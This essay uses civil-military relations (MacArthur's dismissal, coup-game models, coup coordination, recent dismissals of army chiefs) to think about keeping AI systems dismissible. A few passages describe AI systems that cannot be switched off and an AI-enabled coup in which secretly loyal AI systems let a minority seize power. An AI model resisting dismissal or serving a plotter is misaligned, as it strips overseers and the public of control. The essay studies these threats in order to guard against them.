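# Civilian control of armed forces as a model for keeping AI systems dismissible

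## What it takes to dismiss an agent that holds the weapons

Civilian control of the armed forces means that elected or other civilian leaders decide military policy and can dismiss the commanders who carry it out. The arrangement is odd because only the commanders have troops, yet many countries take it for granted. Political scientists have spent some seventy years trying to explain why it holds in some places and fails in others. Governments now hand parts of defence, policing and administration to AI systems, which again raises the question of whether people can take back a task they have delegated to something stronger or more capable than they are.

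### The relief of MacArthur

On 11 April 1951 the White House announced that President Harry Truman had dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander of American and United Nations forces in the Korean War. *Truman vs MacArthur*, in American Heritage, ranks the episode as the most severe test of civilian control in American history. MacArthur held four commands and had an army in the field, and Truman removed him with a four-sentence order. In it, he listed the commands, told MacArthur to hand them over "effective at once" to Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway, and allowed him to travel wherever he chose (Truman Library, 1951).

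MacArthur wanted to widen the war by bombing and blockading China, while Truman and his allies wanted to keep the fighting inside Korea and negotiate an end to it. In December 1950 Truman, with MacArthur in mind, ordered officials to clear any public statement on foreign or military policy with Washington. On 20 March 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, warned MacArthur that an offer of talks was coming. Four days later the newspapers carried a statement of his own, in which he offered to negotiate with the enemy's commanders and hinted at war on the Chinese mainland. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives made public a letter in which MacArthur pressed for victory in Asia.

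Two Senate committees investigated Truman's removal of MacArthur and found it within the president's constitutional powers, though they called the circumstances "a shock to the national pride", according to James Schnabel's *The Relief of MacArthur*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the Korean War. A legal right to withdraw an agent's authority is *formal revocability*. It is easier to get than *effective revocability*, the ability to withdraw that authority in practice even if the agent objects. Truman already had the legal right in August 1950, when he discussed relieving MacArthur but dropped the idea.

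A principal is the person or body that delegates a task and claims the right to take it back, and an agent is the person, organisation or AI system that carries it out. Effective revocability has four requirements. Someone must notice the grounds for dismissal. The principal must be able to decide without the agent's consent. Other people must carry out the decision. The work must continue afterwards, because a principal who cannot do without the agent will tolerate almost anything. Scholars of civil–military relations do not use the list in this form, but each requirement corresponds to something that could have gone wrong when Truman dismissed MacArthur in 1951, and some of those things did go wrong.

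MacArthur's dissent was easy to notice because he voiced it in the newspapers. His less public conduct was harder to monitor. In the summer of 1950 he flew to Formosa (Taiwan) to confer with the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, a trip that the Joint Chiefs had left to his discretion, and sent no report until five days after his return. Meanwhile, officials in Washington read press speculation about secret promises and had no means of checking it. In late October he ignored a directive and ordered all his forces towards the Chinese border, where he was supposed to use only South Korean troops. Neither episode cost him his command. Schnabel attributes the dismissal to MacArthur's protests and public expressions of dissatisfaction, which suggests that Truman found it much easier to act on MacArthur's statements than on his conduct.

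The decision was Truman's alone. In his diary, which the Truman Library also holds, he wrote on 6 April that he had concluded MacArthur must go but was not telling the four advisers he had just called in. Among them, George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, worried that Congress might hold up military spending, and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, favoured dismissal only if the Joint Chiefs were unanimous. The law did not require the Chiefs' agreement, but Truman asked for it and got it on 9 April. Support from the country's most senior officers made it much harder for any soldier to treat the order as a politician's whim. MacArthur had no part in these discussions and did not know they were happening.

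Truman meant Frank Pace, the Secretary of the Army, to deliver MacArthur's dismissal order in Tokyo, but a power unit failed in Pusan and Pace never received his instructions. Word seemed to be getting out in Washington, so Truman brought the notification forward by about twenty hours. One of MacArthur's aides heard the news on the radio and told MacArthur's wife, who told her husband. By MacArthur's account, the official message arrived half an hour later. During that half hour, the commander of a wartime army knew that his government was removing him but had not received the order, and he did not try to exploit the delay. He told General Hickey in Tokyo to telephone Ridgway, and left Hickey in charge until Ridgway could fly in.

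The MacArthur case is weakest as evidence of effective revocability, which depends on what would happen if the agent refused to go. MacArthur fought Truman's policy for months but gave up his command at once when Truman dismissed him, so the case doesn't show whether his staff would have followed his successor, Ridgway, against him.

The war could continue after Truman dismissed MacArthur partly because Ridgway already knew the plan. As commander of the Eighth Army, Ridgway was already running the ground fighting. In *The United Nations Strike Back*, another chapter of the Army history, Schnabel remarks that when Washington asked MacArthur for his plans in February 1951, MacArthur could have forwarded Ridgway's letter unchanged to the same effect. When Ridgway replaced MacArthur, Lieutenant General James Van Fleet took over the Eighth Army, and by mid-June it had reached the line that Ridgway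 intended to hold.

### When the agent is the one who would be called

Most principals can call on someone stronger to enforce a dismissal. A shop owner who fires a manager can change the locks. If the manager will not leave, the owner can call the police, and if the police cannot cope, the government can send troops. But a government that dismisses a general who refuses to go can call only on other soldiers, who may be loyal to him.

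Civilians cannot escape this problem by choosing a harmless army. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver's point that a military needs coercive power to face enemies, and that this power often lets it enforce its will on the community that created it. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) gave the problem its standard form, in which a society wants a military both "strong enough to do anything the civilians ask them to" and "subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize them to do". Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. An army short of money and men may collapse in battle, while a stronger one can overthrow the government it protects. Later theorists have modelled this formally as the guardianship dilemma.

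The failure people fear most is a coup, an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. Feaver notes that even without a coup, a military can drain a society of resources, drag it into wars it did not want, or resist direction and pursue its own interests. The historian Richard Kohn, also quoted by Blankshain, describes how officers can get around civilians without breaking any law by framing the options, tailoring their advice, predicting nasty consequences, leaking, or carrying out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose. MacArthur belongs with these cases because he was trying to change the government's policy and had no plan to overthrow it.

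Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, objects to the common idea that civilian control is intact as long as soldiers follow orders. She argues that open disobedience is rare in democratic armed forces, and that control consists mostly of routine scrutiny through hearings, staff work and budget questions, by civilians who know enough to ask. This is an accurate description of ordinary years, but the scrutiny depends on the power to dismiss, because an officer who expects to keep his post whatever he does has little reason to answer questions fully.

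Scholars' conditions for civilian control overlap with the four requirements. Blankshain reports Lindsay Cohn's finding that the literature largely agrees on three conditions. Civilians must have the institutions and authority to issue orders, they must be free of undue influence when framing them, and soldiers must obey. A principal needs the first two to decide without the agent's consent and the third to carry out the decision. Cohn also lists monitoring among the things that strengthen control, which covers noticing the cause. She does not list the ability to carry on without the agent, perhaps because armies routinely train deputies and so always have a replacement such as Ridgway. A government that buys a critical service from a single supplier cannot assume that it will have a replacement.

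### The right to be wrong

MacArthur knew far more about war than Truman did, yet Truman had the power to dismiss him. Most theorists justify this by distinguishing expertise from authority. Feaver, as quoted by Blankshain, says that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge", or, more bluntly, that civilians have the right to be wrong.

The argument for civilian control rests partly on the limits of military expertise and on accountability. A general may know best how to defeat an army in Manchuria, but military training does not settle whether doing so is worth the lives, the money and the risk to Europe. Brooks writes that elected leaders should have the final say because they represent the population and answer to it. Voters can remove a president who mistakenly enters or leaves a war, but they can't vote out a general.

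Civilians need the power to overrule or dismiss a commander even when they are mistaken. If they could do so only when they were right, somebody would have to judge whether they were right, and the best-qualified judge would usually be the commander. His removal would then depend on his own agreement, and the formal power to dismiss him would be useless. A right to dismiss an agent who objects therefore has to cover mistaken dismissals. This matters most for agents who really are more capable than their principals. General Collins, the Army chief of staff in 1951, reasoned along these lines when he testified that the president was entitled to a field commander more in sympathy with his policies. That argument did not depend on MacArthur being mistaken about China.

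Civilians do get wars wrong, and soldiers die as a result. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, reviews thirty years of American experience and judges that he was "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". He still calls the right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies, but says that it strains military professionalism, and he wants scholars to pay more attention to the norms that build trust between civilians and the military. The right also has limits. Officers may argue against a policy in private, and most accounts, including Samuel Huntington's, make candid advice part of their duty. Civilians' right to choose a bad policy also does not include a right to break the law.

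The civilians' own power is also delegated. Blankshain describes democratic government as a nested delegation, in which the public delegates authority to a government and the government delegates the use of force to the military. Truman was MacArthur's principal and the voters' agent. John Locke gave the classic account of the public's delegation to government in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that rulers and legislatures hold power in trust for particular ends, and that the people keep the power to remove them when they act against that trust. Delegated power is limited to its purpose. In Locke's example, a sergeant may order a soldier up to the mouth of a cannon but may not order him to hand over a penny of his own money.

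Locke wanted the people to judge when they and their ruler disagree about whether the ruler has broken the trust. But Locke also saw that if the ruler rejects their judgment, their only remaining option is what he called an appeal to heaven, meaning resistance by force. The people then have formal revocability, but whether they have effective revocability depends on who wins the fight, which depends heavily on what the army does.

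### Two dangers

An army can fail a democracy by obeying as well as by rebelling. In an *executive coup*, a leader already in office seizes power unlawfully, as when a president cancels an election or stays in office after losing one. Such a leader is at the top of the chain of command and doesn't need to overthrow anyone, but he does need people to carry out his orders.

After his dismissal, MacArthur derided the idea that soldiers owe their first loyalty to "those who temporarily exercise the authority of the executive branch". Andrew Bacevich, in a *Los Angeles Times* article quoted by The American Conservative, calls this an attempt to justify flagrant insubordination and warns that even narrow exceptions to civilian control invite endless trouble. He seems right about MacArthur, since Truman had given him a lawful policy that he disliked. But the word "temporarily" matters, because Truman's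 authority over the army was legitimate partly because it would end, and soldiers who helped him stay past his term would have served him at the country's expense. An officer who refuses to help a president stay on unlawfully leaves the choice of government with the voters, while one who overrides a lawful policy takes part of that choice for himself.

Armies are instructive for AI because they are the longest-running case of people delegating to an agent that knows its trade better than they do and could overpower them. Officials who rely on an AI system for intelligence, logistics or targeting may end up in a similar position. They might need the system's own reports to notice that something was wrong with it, and they might be unable to keep working once they had switched it off. The comparison is far from exact, since an AI system has no pension to lose and no comrades to persuade, but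 it helps distinguish two dangers. The agent may be impossible to dismiss, as when a general refuses to leave or nobody can turn the system off, or it may be so obedient that nobody can remove the person it obeys.

Guarding against a coup can make it harder for voters to remove a president. A president who fears his generals will want forces that answer to him personally, and he may prefer machines to soldiers. If the machines work as he hopes, no commander will remove him. But voters may not be able to either, because there will be no soldiers to refuse his orders.

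## When a strong guard stays loyal and when it turns

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a dangerous enemy can discourage a coup, because an officer who seizes power must then face that enemy. When soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, for example, the state still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight. If the enemy is dangerous enough, ruling may not be worth the trouble of taking over. McMahon and Slantchev argue that the usual view overlooks this. On that view, a dangerous enemy makes the guardianship dilemma worse, because the government needs a stronger army to fight the enemy and a stronger army is better placed to carry out a coup.

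### The general's choice

The model has two players, a ruler (the principal) and a general (the agent). The ruler first picks a general and gives him military resources, *m*, which cost her one unit each. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup or stay loyal. Finally, a threat of size *T* arrives from outside the government, such as an invasion or a domestic rebellion, and whoever is in charge must defeat it or lose everything.

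The same formula gives the general's chance of winning any fight:

θm / (θm + opponent's resources)

Here θ is the general's competence, and θm is his effective strength. The ruler's own guard has resources of 1, so a general with a strength of 4 beats it four times in five. He beats a threat of size 4 half the time.

Payoffs run from 0, for someone dead or in prison, to 1, for someone who rules in person. The general's place in the existing order gives him a payoff of *b*, which is higher if he comes from a group the regime favours. Attempting a coup lowers his payoff by *c* whether or not it succeeds. McMahon and Slantchev assume that *b* + *c* is less than 1, since otherwise no general would revolt even if he were certain to win.

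A loyal general keeps *b* if he defeats the threat, so loyalty is worth:

b × θm/(θm + T)

A general who revolts has to win twice, first against the guard and then against the threat. A coup is worth:

θm/(θm + 1) × θm/(θm + T) − c

He stays loyal if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Moving *c* to one side, multiplying through by (θm + T) and solving for *T* gives the loyalty condition:

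T ≥ (θm/c) × [θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)]

The right-hand side is a threshold. Below it the general revolts, and at or above it he stays loyal.

A general with θ = 1, m = 4, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2 has a 0.8 chance of beating the guard, so the threshold is (4/0.2) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 4.

| Threat *T* | Chance of defeating it | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.44 | Coup |
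| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Loyal (indifferent) |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 | Loyal |

The larger threat makes both a coup and loyalty less valuable to the guard, but it lowers the value of the coup more. It reduces the value of ruling and the value of keeping his post in the same proportion, while the coup still subtracts a fixed 0.2. The extra value of ruling exceeds 0.2 when T = 1 but not when T = 8.

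Changing one number at a time shows how much each of them matters.

| Change from the example | Threshold | At T = 1 | At T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Coup | Loyal |
| Competence θ rises to 2 | about 11.6 | Coup | Coup |
| Resources *m* fall to 2 | about 0.7 | Loyal | Loyal |
| Coup cost *c* rises to 0.3 | about 1.3 | Coup | Loyal |
| Status quo benefit *b* rises to 0.6 | 0 | Loyal | Loyal |

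Doubling the general's competence has the same effect as doubling his resources, because only their product enters the condition. A more competent general is therefore more dangerous at any level of funding. Raising *b* from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps him loyal even with no outside threat.

The threshold also depends on the cost of a coup, *c*. In the original example, it rises to 12 if *c* falls to 0.1, and to 156 if *c* falls to 0.01. If *c* is zero, the size of the threat no longer affects the comparison, because it scales both payoffs equally. Loyalty then requires b ≥ θm/(θm + 1), so this general stays loyal only if his post is worth at least 0.8 of supreme power. That figure approaches 1 as he gets stronger. A common enemy therefore restrains an agent only if revolt is costly for that agent, and it may not be for an AI system.

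### What the ruler knows

If the ruler knows the size of the threat, she can also work out how much strength the general can hold without revolting and give him no more than that. McMahon and Slantchev's plots use b = 0.25, c = 0.3 and a highly competent general with θ = 16. Against a threat of 4, the ruler does best to give him a strength of 4, after allowing for the price of resources. He would stay loyal with anything up to about 4.5, so she can safely do this. Against a weaker threat of 1, she would prefer a strength of 3, but he would revolt with anything above about 2.2, so she has to keep the army weaker than she would like. Limiting him to 2.2 lowers her chance of surviving from 75 to 69 per cent.

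The ruler would never knowingly hire a general who was certain to revolt. To survive, she would have to defeat him and then face the threat herself, so she would do better to keep the resources and face the threat without him. When both sides know the threat, the model therefore has no coups in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by choosing differently. The ruler picks the most competent general available and controls him through the resources she gives him, contrary to the common belief that nervous rulers prefer loyal but mediocre generals.

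Real armies do overthrow governments, so something must stop rulers from calculating correctly. McMahon and Slantchev's explanation is that the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. Suppose the general can see whether the threat is 1 or 4, while the ruler can only guess.

The ruler can give the guard a strength of 2.2. He then stays loyal whether the threat is large or small, but if it turns out to be 4, he defeats it only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a properly funded army. Or she can give him a strength close to 4. He stays loyal if the threat is large. If it is small, he knows that he can take power and keep it, and her chance of surviving both the coup and the enemy is about one in 25. The stronger guard is therefore better for her only if she is roughly 96 per cent sure that the threat is large. The figures are illustrative, but they show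 why a ruler who fears a coup may leave a country badly defended against a large threat, even when she thinks that threat is fairly likely.

This failure is hard to monitor because the general's loyalty depends on a fact about the enemy. He can revolt without any change in character or any earlier suspicious act, so a ruler who watched only his conduct would miss the danger. McMahon and Slantchev attribute the gap between the ruler's knowledge and the military's to specialisation, since the armed forces gather and interpret much of the intelligence about the threats they exist to fight. The dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the military's, which is a reason for civilians to have sources of intelligence that don't depend on the people they are trying to control.

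### Pay, promises and standing aside

McMahon and Slantchev treat *b* as fixed and assume that the general will receive it. Other economists and political scientists see the problem as whether the general will receive it. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study governments that know a strong army may later turn on them. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise the model, a government can buy loyalty with wages, but if social conflict over public spending is severe enough, it cannot commit to paying an army of the ideal size enough to keep it loyal. It then settles for a smaller, weaker army that it can afford to keep loyal.

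McMahon and Slantchev object that Besley and Robinson's model cannot explain coups, because in it the government always shrinks the army in time, so coups never happen. Coups never happen in McMahon and Slantchev's own model either, unless they assume the ruler cannot observe the threat, so the objection shows only that both models need some further source of error. The two models lead to different advice. If Besley and Robinson are right, a government should look for a way to guarantee military pay, and better intelligence about the enemy would help little.

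*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) further explains why promises to soldiers fail. In its model, a rich elite can build an army to hold off democracy. The elite may pay soldiers an efficiency wage, which is enough to make them unwilling to risk their jobs, or pay them less and accept the risk of a military takeover. If democracy comes anyway, the new government inherits the army but no longer needs as many soldiers for repression. Everyone knows it will cut the army once it safely can, so soldiers can't trust its promises of future pay. What it can pay them immediately may be less than they would get from a military dictatorship, which gives them a reason to seize power before the cuts.

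In the worked example, a post worth 0.6 keeps the general loyal at any level of threat. But if he expects the government to cut the post's value to 0.4 next year, he will act as if the cut had already happened and revolt whenever the threat is below 4.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the government's promise to keep paying its soldiers is so hard to keep. They argue that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup should make it keep paying. But this works only while the danger lasts. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, soldiers fear what will happen once reform has removed their power to object, and today's coup threat doesn't reassure them about that.

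Acemoglu and colleagues find that a foreign enemy helps here too, but for a different reason. Citizens who need an army for national defence will keep paying for one, so their promises to it become credible. This seems to conflict with the requirement that work can continue after a dismissal. A principal who can do without an agent is free to dismiss him but cannot easily convince him that he has a future. Armies partly avoid this conflict because a government can need an office without needing the person who holds it. In 1951 the United States needed a commander in Korea, which reassured the officer corps, but it could replace MacArthur with Ridgway.

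Both models assume that a general who does not attempt a coup will fight for the ruler. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022), the general can also be disloyal by doing nothing while a popular uprising or rebellion removes the ruler. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers may have little to gain by fighting to prevent one.

In Paine's appendix, the army prefers fighting for the ruler to standing aside only if its position under her is worth at least

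t × [(1 − g)/p + g]

where *t* is the value of its position under the new regime, *p* is its chance of defeating the challengers, and *g* is the share of *t* that it would still get after fighting them and losing. The required value rises as *p* falls. A stronger challenger therefore makes standing aside more attractive, which is the reverse of its effect on coups.

This difference is enough to reverse the earlier result. Suppose the general from the first example could expect 0.3 under the challengers if he stood aside, and half that if he fought them and lost. At T = 8, defending the ruler is now worth about 0.23 to him, less than the 0.3 he expects from standing aside, so he stands aside. At T = 1 he still prefers a coup. The strong threat that kept him loyal in McMahon and Slantchev's model now leaves the ruler without her army when she needs it.

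This reasoning applies only if the army has a future under the challengers. If *t* is zero, the army has no reason to let them win. Paine concludes that only radical movements that endanger the whole elite reliably keep a competent army loyal to a dictator, and that dictators therefore put competence first in fewer situations than earlier theories suggested. A dictator's subjects may be glad of an army that stands aside, but the same choice would be disastrous for an elected government facing an armed faction.

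### Whether outside threats keep armies loyal

Scholars disagreed about when strong militaries stay loyal long before anyone built a formal model. The political scientist Harold Lasswell feared that prolonged military crisis would produce a "garrison state" in which power passed to the generals. The sociologist Stanislaw Andreski thought it was idle soldiers who meddled in politics. In *Civilian Control of the Military*, Desch (1999) sides mostly with Andreski but distinguishes foreign threats from domestic ones.

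| | High external threat | Low external threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Low internal threat** | Good control | Mixed control |
| **High internal threat** | Poor control | Worst control |

Desch argues that a foreign enemy tends to bring experienced civilians to power, unite government institutions and turn the army's attention outwards. Internal conflict divides the civilians and draws soldiers into politics, especially when it threatens the army itself. He judges control by who prevails when civilian and military preferences differ, so his measure includes disputes far short of a coup. By that measure, control weakened in both the United States and Russia after the Cold War, although Lasswell's reasoning implied that it would strengthen.

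His cases also include Germany in the First World War, where the generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff came to dominate the government while the country faced a severe external threat. This fits the table if Germany also faced a serious internal threat. But Desch accepts that peacetime threats can be partly a matter of perception, and that his theory is least decisive when external and internal threats are both high or both low. In those cases he turns to military doctrine, especially whether it prepares the army for use at home or abroad. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute.

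McMahon and Slantchev agree with Desch that a serious threat discourages revolt, but they deny that it explains the pattern of coups, because a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can keep her army loyal at any threat level. They also treat a rebellion like an invasion, whereas Desch regards internal threats as the most dangerous kind for civilian control. Paine's argument suggests one reason to distinguish the two, because an army can often expect some future under domestic challengers but usually less under a foreign conqueror.

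The statistical evidence favours the view that long wars protect governments from their own soldiers. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) used event history models, which estimate how the risk of an event changes with circumstances over time. They found that coup risk declines during prolonged conflict between states, and found no evidence that war increases it. Arbatli and Arbatli (2014) linked even international crises to a lower risk of coups.

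Three explanations fit a lower risk of coups in wartime, and these results do not show which mechanism is at work. McMahon and Slantchev report that Talmadge and Piplani think war leaves plotters with fewer opportunities and less idea of who would join them, while Arbatli and Arbatli think a crisis rallies the public and makes promises to the military more credible. McMahon and Slantchev's own explanation is that fighting reveals how serious the threat is, so the ruler and the general stop disagreeing about it. They predict that coups are most likely in long periods of peace, less likely in a crisis and least likely in a long war. Testing their explanation directly would require measuring how far rulers and generals disagree, which McMahon and Slantchev concede is difficult to observe.

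Rulers also have some choice about which conflicts they enter. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, used global data from 1962 to 2000 to test a theory that leaders use conflict abroad to protect a weak position at home. He found support for the prediction that autocrats lose this incentive as their militaries become better funded. If insecure leaders seek out conflict, the countries at war will include many that were already prone to coups, and war will look more dangerous to governments than it is. That would make Talmadge and Piplani's result more striking. But the opposite bias is also possible, because a ruler who distrusts her army may avoid war, and the governments that do fight would then tend to be those whose soldiers were already reliable.

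How a conflict ends may also matter. *Crises and Crisis Generations*, a dissertation on military participation in politics, links defeats and stalemates to soldiers withdrawing from government faster. In its main case, China, the Korean War prompted one wave of professionalisation soon afterwards and another in the 1980s, when officers who had served in Korea as juniors had reached senior posts. A model that ends when the army meets the threat cannot represent the second wave, which came thirty years later.

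### What the models leave out

McMahon and Slantchev's game is played once, so it does not cover the ruler's position after a victory, when she has a large army and no enemy to keep it loyal. They suggest that rulers might keep rivalries going for this reason. They also assume that everything the army owns is as useful in a coup as in a war, although they accept that submarines and fighter jets are of little use for seizing a capital. A government can therefore sometimes improve its defenses without an equal increase in the danger of a coup, by buying weapons that work only against foreigners.

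The model also assumes that a coup does not damage the army, so the general is equally strong against the outside threat whether he has stayed loyal or has just fought his way into power. If a coup split or exhausted his forces, he would be less able to deal with the enemy afterwards, and a large threat would discourage him from attempting one even if the attempt had no other downside for him. The model may therefore understate how much a foreign enemy protects the government.

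The model applies whether or not the ruler holds power lawfully. Loyalty means not attempting a coup, so the condition that keeps a general loyal to an elected president keeps him just as loyal after the president has cancelled the next election. Higher pay, greater losses from a coup and a frightening enemy all make an army safer for whoever is in charge, so they offer no protection against an executive coup.

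The ruler also never dismisses the general, who chooses only between staging a coup and keeping his post. At T = 8, the general in the first example stays loyal because his post is worth 0.4. If the ruler orders him to leave with nothing while he still commands his forces, *b* drops to zero, the threshold rises from 4 to 12, and he revolts. A retirement worth 0.2 lowers the threshold to 8, just low enough for him to leave quietly. An agent can be entirely reliable in his post and still resist losing it, so whether he can be dismissed depends partly on having a safe and comfortable exit.

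That calculation assumes that the troops would still follow a general the government had dismissed. McMahon and Slantchev treat an army's strength as something its commander holds, and they set aside how plotters organise a coup. A real general would have to persuade other officers to join him, and each of them would be trying to guess what the others would do.

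## Why an order of dismissal is obeyed

When a government dismisses a general, the officers below him have to decide whose orders to follow. They will follow his successor if most of them expect their colleagues to do so, but if most expect their colleagues to stay with the old commander, the dismissal may lead to a coup.

### Two commanders who want to agree

The political scientist Naunihal Singh used this idea in *Seizing Power* (2014) to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. The book covers attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and looks closely at seven in Ghana. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to the definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Earlier writers treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as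 a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

Officers want to match their colleagues because they fear punishment if they end up on the losing side and civil war if the army splits. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that some officers back the side that seems to be winning even though they would prefer the other. He also says that the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither side won outright, still troubles soldiers.

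Singh's formal model is the "battle of the sexes", according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In this game, two players want different outcomes, but both would rather agree than split. It also fits a dismissal. Suppose a government has replaced a general, and two brigade commanders must each decide whom to follow. Commander A prefers the successor and Commander B prefers the old general. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first.

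| | B follows the successor | B follows the old general |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the successor** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A follows the old general** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either both commanders follow the successor or both follow the old general, and in each case a commander who switched alone would get nothing.

Let *p* be B's estimate of the chance that A will follow the successor. Following the successor is worth 2*p* to B, and following the old general is worth 3(1 − *p*). B therefore accepts the dismissal if *p* is at least 0.6, even though he prefers the old general. By the same arithmetic, A prefers the successor but follows the old general if he thinks the chance that B will accept the dismissal is below 0.4. A rumour that changes these estimates can therefore reverse the result even if no one's loyalties change.

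A small part of an army can defeat the rest when soldiers don't know whom the others support. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, imagines plotters who control a tenth of the troops. If two thirds of the army supports the government and everyone knows it, the plotters lose. But if those soldiers are unsure of one another, and the radio reports only that the plotters have won, each may stay silent because nobody else is objecting. Davidson thinks an automated force could fail in the same way. If a tenth of its AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that tenth would be enough for a coup to succeed.

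### Broadcasts and their limits

Singh's account explains why plotters so often head for the television station. They want every unit to hear that the matter is settled and to know that the others have heard it too. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, stresses that for Singh, what plotters broadcast matters as much as controlling the transmitter. They should announce that they have already won and spend little time justifying themselves. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

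Announcing a coup on air is often not enough to make it succeed. Soldiers in Turkey took over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk in July 2016, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had taken power, but the president declared the coup foiled a few hours later (Newsday, 2025). These failures weaken the case for seizing a station more than they weaken the idea that expectations decide coups, since Erdogan won partly by showing that he was alive and free. A failed coup in Ghana in 1967 is harder for Singh to explain, because the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested them. In her Strategy Bridge review, Beth Rabinowitz takes this as a sign that loyalty mattered more than messaging. Explanations based on expectations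 also risk being circular, because researchers usually infer what officers expected from what they did.

Orbach objects that Singh leaves out ideology. In February 1936 junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided generals seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and no one with influence could keep supporting it. Orbach uses this as evidence against Singh, but it also suggests how authority shapes expectations. Japanese officers revered the emperor and knew that their colleagues did too, so once he gave the order, each could expect the others to obey. A lawful president who dismisses a general has a weaker form of the same advantage, because officers with no other way to predict what their colleagues will do can guess that they will follow the law.

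### The agents best placed to resist

Singh groups coups by their leaders' rank (generals, majors to colonels, and captains and below) and finds that the chance of success rises with rank. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) quantify a similar pattern for 1950 to 2017 in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*. They distinguish elite officers, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and junta members, from combat officers, who have no share in political power.

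| Coups led by | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | about 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | about 83 | 29% |
| All officers | 477 | 229 | 48% |

Singh's explanation is that a general can use his standing and connections to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. He can call the senior commanders together, announce that they all support him, and wait for someone to disagree. In a review of Singh's book, also titled *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that higher rank may simply bring more troops and weapons.

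*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) offers a third explanation. It argues that plotters launch a coup only once the odds justify the risk, so success rates reflect how much risk they will accept. Generals with comfortable posts may wait for better odds than captains do, and would then succeed more often even if they were no more persuasive. All three explanations describe a problem for a government that wants to dismiss its chief of staff, because he is likely to have connections, troops and the patience to wait for good odds.

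Counts of coups vary with the definition, but about half of attempts succeed in all the main lists.

| List | Period | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 |

The last row comes from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses broader categories. The table leaves out the project's 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Powell and Thyne, whose list many scholars use, count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

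Coups are rarer than they were in the Cold War, when there were about ten attempts a year by Singh's estimate, but they have not stopped. In December 2025 allAfrica counted 11 successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020 and five failures. Two of the successes, in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and the failure in Benin came within eight weeks of one another in late 2025 (DW, *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups*, 2025). Powell and Thyne have provisionally recorded another attempt, in Niger on 29 August 2026. According to Moutila's *Niger* (2026), young officers from regional bases attacked the presidential palace, the state television station and the airport, and the presidential guard drove them back.

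### Dismissals that held and dismissals that did not

President Volodymyr Zelensky replaced Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhny, on 8 February 2024, in the middle of a war. In a Ukrainian poll from December 2023, 88 per cent of respondents trusted Zaluzhny and 62 per cent trusted the president. Rumours of his removal had circulated for more than a week, so Zaluzhny had time to resist. Instead, he appeared in a photograph with Zelensky and publicly accepted that the army needed a new approach. Officers who wondered whether their colleagues would rally to him could see that he was not asking them to. Zelensky gave him the country's highest honour the day after the dismissal and named him ambassador to London a month later. Zaluzhny's successor, Oleksandr Syrsky, already commanded the ground forces.

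On 12 October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, tried to replace his army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, who was flying home from Sri Lanka. Sharif named the head of the ISI, an intelligence service, as the new chief, and state television announced the change. The corps commander in Rawalpindi and the chief of the general staff refused to accept the new chief. Soldiers went to the television station to stop the announcement. The prime minister's military secretary had them disarmed, but a larger group of soldiers then took the station off the air. Sharif's officials tried to stop Musharraf's plane from landing at Karachi, but troops seized the airport. By the next morning Musharraf was running the country.

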